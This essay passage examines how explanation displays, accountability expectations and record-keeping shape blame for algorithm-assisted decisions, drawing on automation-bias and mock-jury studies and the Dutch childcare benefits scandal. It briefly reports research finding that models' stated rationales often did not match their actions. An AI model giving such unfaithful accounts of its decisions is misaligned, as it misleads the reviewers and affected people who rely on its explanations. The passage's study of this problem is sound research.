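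The display probably changes the officer's position most. An officer who saw only "31%" can reply that nothing on the screen gave any reason to suspect the address, but an officer whose screen listed "Neighbourhood: +9 points" can't. The display therefore makes the officer answerable for more under Baum and colleagues' test of what someone was in a position to know, even if it never improves a decision. However, *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* points out that explaining a decision informed by an algorithm also means explaining how the output influenced the person who decided, which the display doesn't show.

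The applicant can question the bank but can't punish it, so a more informative letter mainly helps by giving them evidence to take to a reviewer or a regulator. A single display provides little evidence for holding the vendor accountable, but a bank that stores thousands of factor lists can find out how often neighbourhood was the deciding factor and ask the vendor why. If the lists come from a post-hoc method, the vendor can respond that the lists misdescribe the model.

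### Does an explanation make the decision feel like the model's?

An officer who thinks of a decision as the software's has less reason to check it. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations encourage this attitude. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing a model's. About half of them also saw a list of factors produced with SHAP. The researchers altered some of the inputs so that the model was right only half the time, and did not tell participants how well they had done.

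Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and how competent the model seemed, and how much they attributed the outcome to it. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to "harmful changes", in which someone switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one. Each coefficient below is roughly the change in one measure, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the other.

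| Path | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Seeing explanations → model seems transparent | 0.192 |
| Model seems transparent → model seems competent | 0.796 |
| Model seems transparent → outcome seems the model's doing | 0.664 |
| Model seems competent → harmful changes | 0.265 |
| Outcome seems the model's doing → harmful changes | 0.327 |
| Model seems transparent → harmful changes, directly | −0.255 |

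Perceived transparency had indirect effects on harmful changes of 0.211 through competence (0.796 × 0.265) and 0.217 through responsibility (0.664 × 0.327). Together these outweigh its direct effect of −0.255 and leave a total of +0.173, so people who found the model more transparent made more harmful changes overall. They also made more beneficial changes, by almost the same amount (0.174), so they seem to have switched more readily in both directions.

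Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency shifts responsibility toward the model and so encourages people to over-rely on it. The experiment supports this less firmly than the table suggests, because it randomized only who saw the explanations. The other paths are correlations between ratings people gave after the task. Someone who had switched to the model's answers several times could accurately report that the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation", so the switching may have led to the rating rather than the reverse.

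The direct comparison between the two groups is much weaker. Seeing explanations correlated at 0.10 with crediting the model for the outcome and at 0.105 with harmful changes. With 200 people, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect of explanations on harmful changes along the connecting paths is 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03 standard deviations.

The ratings also measured credit more than blame. One item was that the AI "should get credit for most of what was accomplished". An officer could agree with that and still accept that they would have to defend the refusal.

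### Does expecting to answer for a decision make people check?

Organisations can also change what users expect to happen afterwards, without changing the display. Psychologists began testing this on flight simulators, where people often follow a faulty aid even when they could detect its errors. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes students who knew that their instruments were always accurate and that their automated aid was not. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

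In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people they made accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than people who did not expect to account for themselves.

Later and related experiments had more mixed results. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied professional pilots and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students looked for targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, except among those who were accountable for their performance.

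In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people shortlisted job applicants using an AI-based dashboard. One group learned beforehand that the system could make errors, another learned that they were responsible for the decision, and a third received only general information. The warning about errors led people to check the applicants' details more thoroughly, and people who checked more tended to choose better applicants. The reminder about responsibility had no such effect.

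A likely reason is that being told "you are responsible" differs from expecting a particular person to ask about a particular file. Matschak and colleagues suggest displaying the line "Final decision authority remains with you", but they didn't test it, and the result from Kupfer and colleagues gives little reason to expect it to help much. Requiring a second signature may not help much either, since Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

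According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability. That seems a fair reading of these studies, though they are too few and too different to show which kind of accountability works. None of them tested an explanation display, so they can't show how an officer who expects to be questioned would use one.

### How jurors and the public assign blame

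What professionals expect from a supervisor or a court will depend on how supervisors and courts judge them. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* wondered about this, and one asked of AI-supported recommendations, "How do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

Mock-jury experiments suggest that agreeing with the software is a partial defence. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In a case of bleeding in the brain, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

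When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. A court may find this error rate more useful than a heatmap, although it describes the system's record and doesn't explain anything about the scan.

The same research team then varied how the radiologist had worked. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI alert about a brain bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it before and after. The mistake and the harm were identical, so jurors seem to have treated the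 extra reading as evidence of care. The equivalent for a loan officer would be to record an opinion before seeing the recommendation.

Professionals could also learn from these verdicts to defer to AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". If they agree with a false alarm, the harm, such as extra scans and anxiety, falls mostly on patients. Loan officers may have a similar incentive at a bank where a supervisor investigates every bad loan they approved against the model's advice but never reviews refusals.

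*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) extended this work beyond American juries. Court-appointed medical experts carry great weight in Germany, so the researchers surveyed 248 German physicians as well as 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople. Everyone read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor chose either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended one of the two doses. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's choice was on a scale from 1 to 7.

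| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.29. For German physicians, the AI's agreement raised the rating most when the doctor departed from standard care, by 0.76 points. For German laypeople, it made a significant difference only when the doctor gave the standard dose.

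Tacconelli and colleagues collected these answers in 2023 and 2024. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had earlier tested the same scenario on 2,000 Americans, with similar results (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Overruling the AI made doctors look less reasonable but not unreasonable, since all the averages are above the middle of the scale.

The radiology and chemotherapy studies varied the AI's advice but did not show judges an explanation display. If an officer overrode the model, a display could help the officer by proving that the model had relied on the address. It could equally hurt an officer who ignored a good explanation on the screen.

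*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four lending studies with about 1,800 people. Participants considered a story in which a two-member team at a bank made a mistake, such as rejecting applicants in a discriminatory way, and it was unclear who had caused it. They held the human employee more responsible when the other team member was an AI system than when it was another person. The difference was 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and it appeared even when participants imagined being the employee themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to people seeing the AI as less autonomous.

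*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a much smaller effect in the same direction. When someone followed selfish advice, observers assigned 37.8 points of responsibility to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI one.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict these. In one scenario, 50 people rated the AI system's blame at 78 out of 100 and its user's at 45. But that study compared an AI with its user, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person working with an AI to a person working with a colleague. People could blame the AI more than the officer and still blame the officer more than they would if a colleague had given the same advice.

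### Can explanations move the blame?

Some researchers worry that explanation displays help the people responsible for a system escape accountability. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that the software itself could attract the blame. We blame people partly for the reasons they acted on, and a system that gives reasons looks as if it acts on them. This could draw attention away from the company that built it.

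Blame could also fall on the person the decision is about. A counterfactual such as "with lower debts you would have been approved" is supposed to give the applicant some control, but it also makes the refusal look like the applicant's own doing, even if they have no realistic way to reduce their debts. Lima and colleagues add that if explanations are supposed to equip victims to prove discrimination, the work of proving it falls on people who neither understand nor control the system. Companies choose what to explain, so they could deliberately exploit these effects.

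The user is exposed for a different reason. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. The loan officer is a good example, since their name is on a refusal that the vendor's model and the committee's cut-off largely determined. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, a 2026 article, describes the same danger for psychiatrists, who may remain liable even when they defer to the software in practice. A factor list could leave the officer more exposed, because the bank can say that they had everything they needed to catch the error.

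Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha later tested part of the argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). In the first study, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. The system either gave no explanation, cited her lack of experience, or stated that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Compared with no explanation, citing experience made no difference to how much people blamed the system, the system's developer or the company using it. Citing her sex increased blame on the system's developer and the company, but not on the system. A second study, with 406 people and a scenario about a hospital that misjudged a patient's condition, found a broadly similar pattern.

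In the test, explaining a decision did not by itself turn the software into a scapegoat, a risk raised in the 2022 paper. But the test covered only one of the proposed routes. It didn't measure blame on the decision subject, and the "user" was an organisation, so it can't show whether an individual officer would have become a crumple zone.

The discriminatory explanation also supports the main reply to the blame-shifting argument, that nobody can be questioned about a decision without an account of it. People could hold the company responsible for discriminating against Taylor only once they knew about it. But real systems rarely display such damning explanations. A company that could choose its explanation would cite her experience and, judging by these results, would be blamed no more than a company that explained nothing.

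Nguyen and colleagues extend the reply by arguing that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not hidden internal processes, so even a rationale that a model writes after the fact is worth storing. Questioning does begin with the actor's explanation, but a competent forum then tests it against other evidence. The paper's own experiments show why it should, because the models' stated rationales often did not match their actions.

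The two sides are closer than they first appear. Lima and colleagues accept that explainable systems are necessary, but object to relying on post-hoc explanations that the developer controls. They propose models that people can interpret directly, records of the whole process and binding regulation. The reply shows that a forum needs an account, but not that the account has to come from a display.

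### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a model to decide which applications for childcare benefit to examine more closely. The model gave each application a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, they were given no information about why an application had scored high.

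The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made many repay years of benefits over small errors. The model was only part of the cause. Many of the families came under suspicion in separate fraud investigations, and the authority applied the repayment rules so strictly that a family could have to repay everything it had received because of a missing signature. When parents asked for their files, some got pages almost entirely blacked out.

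Parents, a lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament worked persistently to uncover who was responsible. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including in the risk model.

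A line reading "Nationality: not Dutch" beside the score might have alerted an official to the problem years earlier. But the official would still have needed the authority to clear the family and someone willing to hear that the model was discriminating. The line would not have helped the parents, because they would never have seen it. The forums that eventually established responsibility did so by obtaining documents and questioning people, and they examined the law and how the courts had applied it as well as the model.

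### What accountability needs beyond the display

**A stored record.** The mock jurors could treat two readings of a scan differently only because the case file described both. A loan record should cover the decisions made before the officer saw the case, as well as the officer's screen and stated reasons. Lima and colleagues build on Cobbe and co-authors' reviewability framework, which calls for records from the moment an organisation commissions a system. A reviewer could then see who approved the 25% cut-off and the use of neighbourhoods, and question them. Without those earlier records, the officer's click is the only human act on file, and the officer can become a crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's decisions.

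It is unfair to hold a loan officer accountable for a refusal they couldn't realistically have prevented, even if they had a formal right to override the recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Officers need enough time to make corrections, and they need to know that a reasonable override won't count against them if the loan isn't repaid. Where the bank can't offer both, the people who designed the process should answer for its results.

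A supervisor acting as the forum can judge from the stored screen whether the officer responded sensibly to it, but not whether the screen was accurate. To judge accuracy, the supervisor needs the applicant's data, the model or a way to test it, and the model's error rate. The radiology jurors reached different verdicts once they had an error rate. The bank will usually depend on the vendor for some of this, so it has to secure access in the contract before anything goes wrong. The forum also needs some independence, since a manager who set the officers' targets is badly placed to judge whether those targets left time to check the model's recommendations.

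To contest a decision, the applicant needs something specific to dispute and someone with the power to change the decision. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) calls the minimum a "falsifier", a contrastive explanation that gives an intervention something specific to act on. In the loan case it might read: "We would have approved this application if our records had not shown missed payments in March and April." An applicant who paid on time can answer that with a bank statement. The paper also warns that a completed form may not describe the actual decision, so the reviewer has to rerun the case with the corrected data and see whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, the letter gave the wrong reason, and the bank has to explain that error as well as the incorrect payment record.
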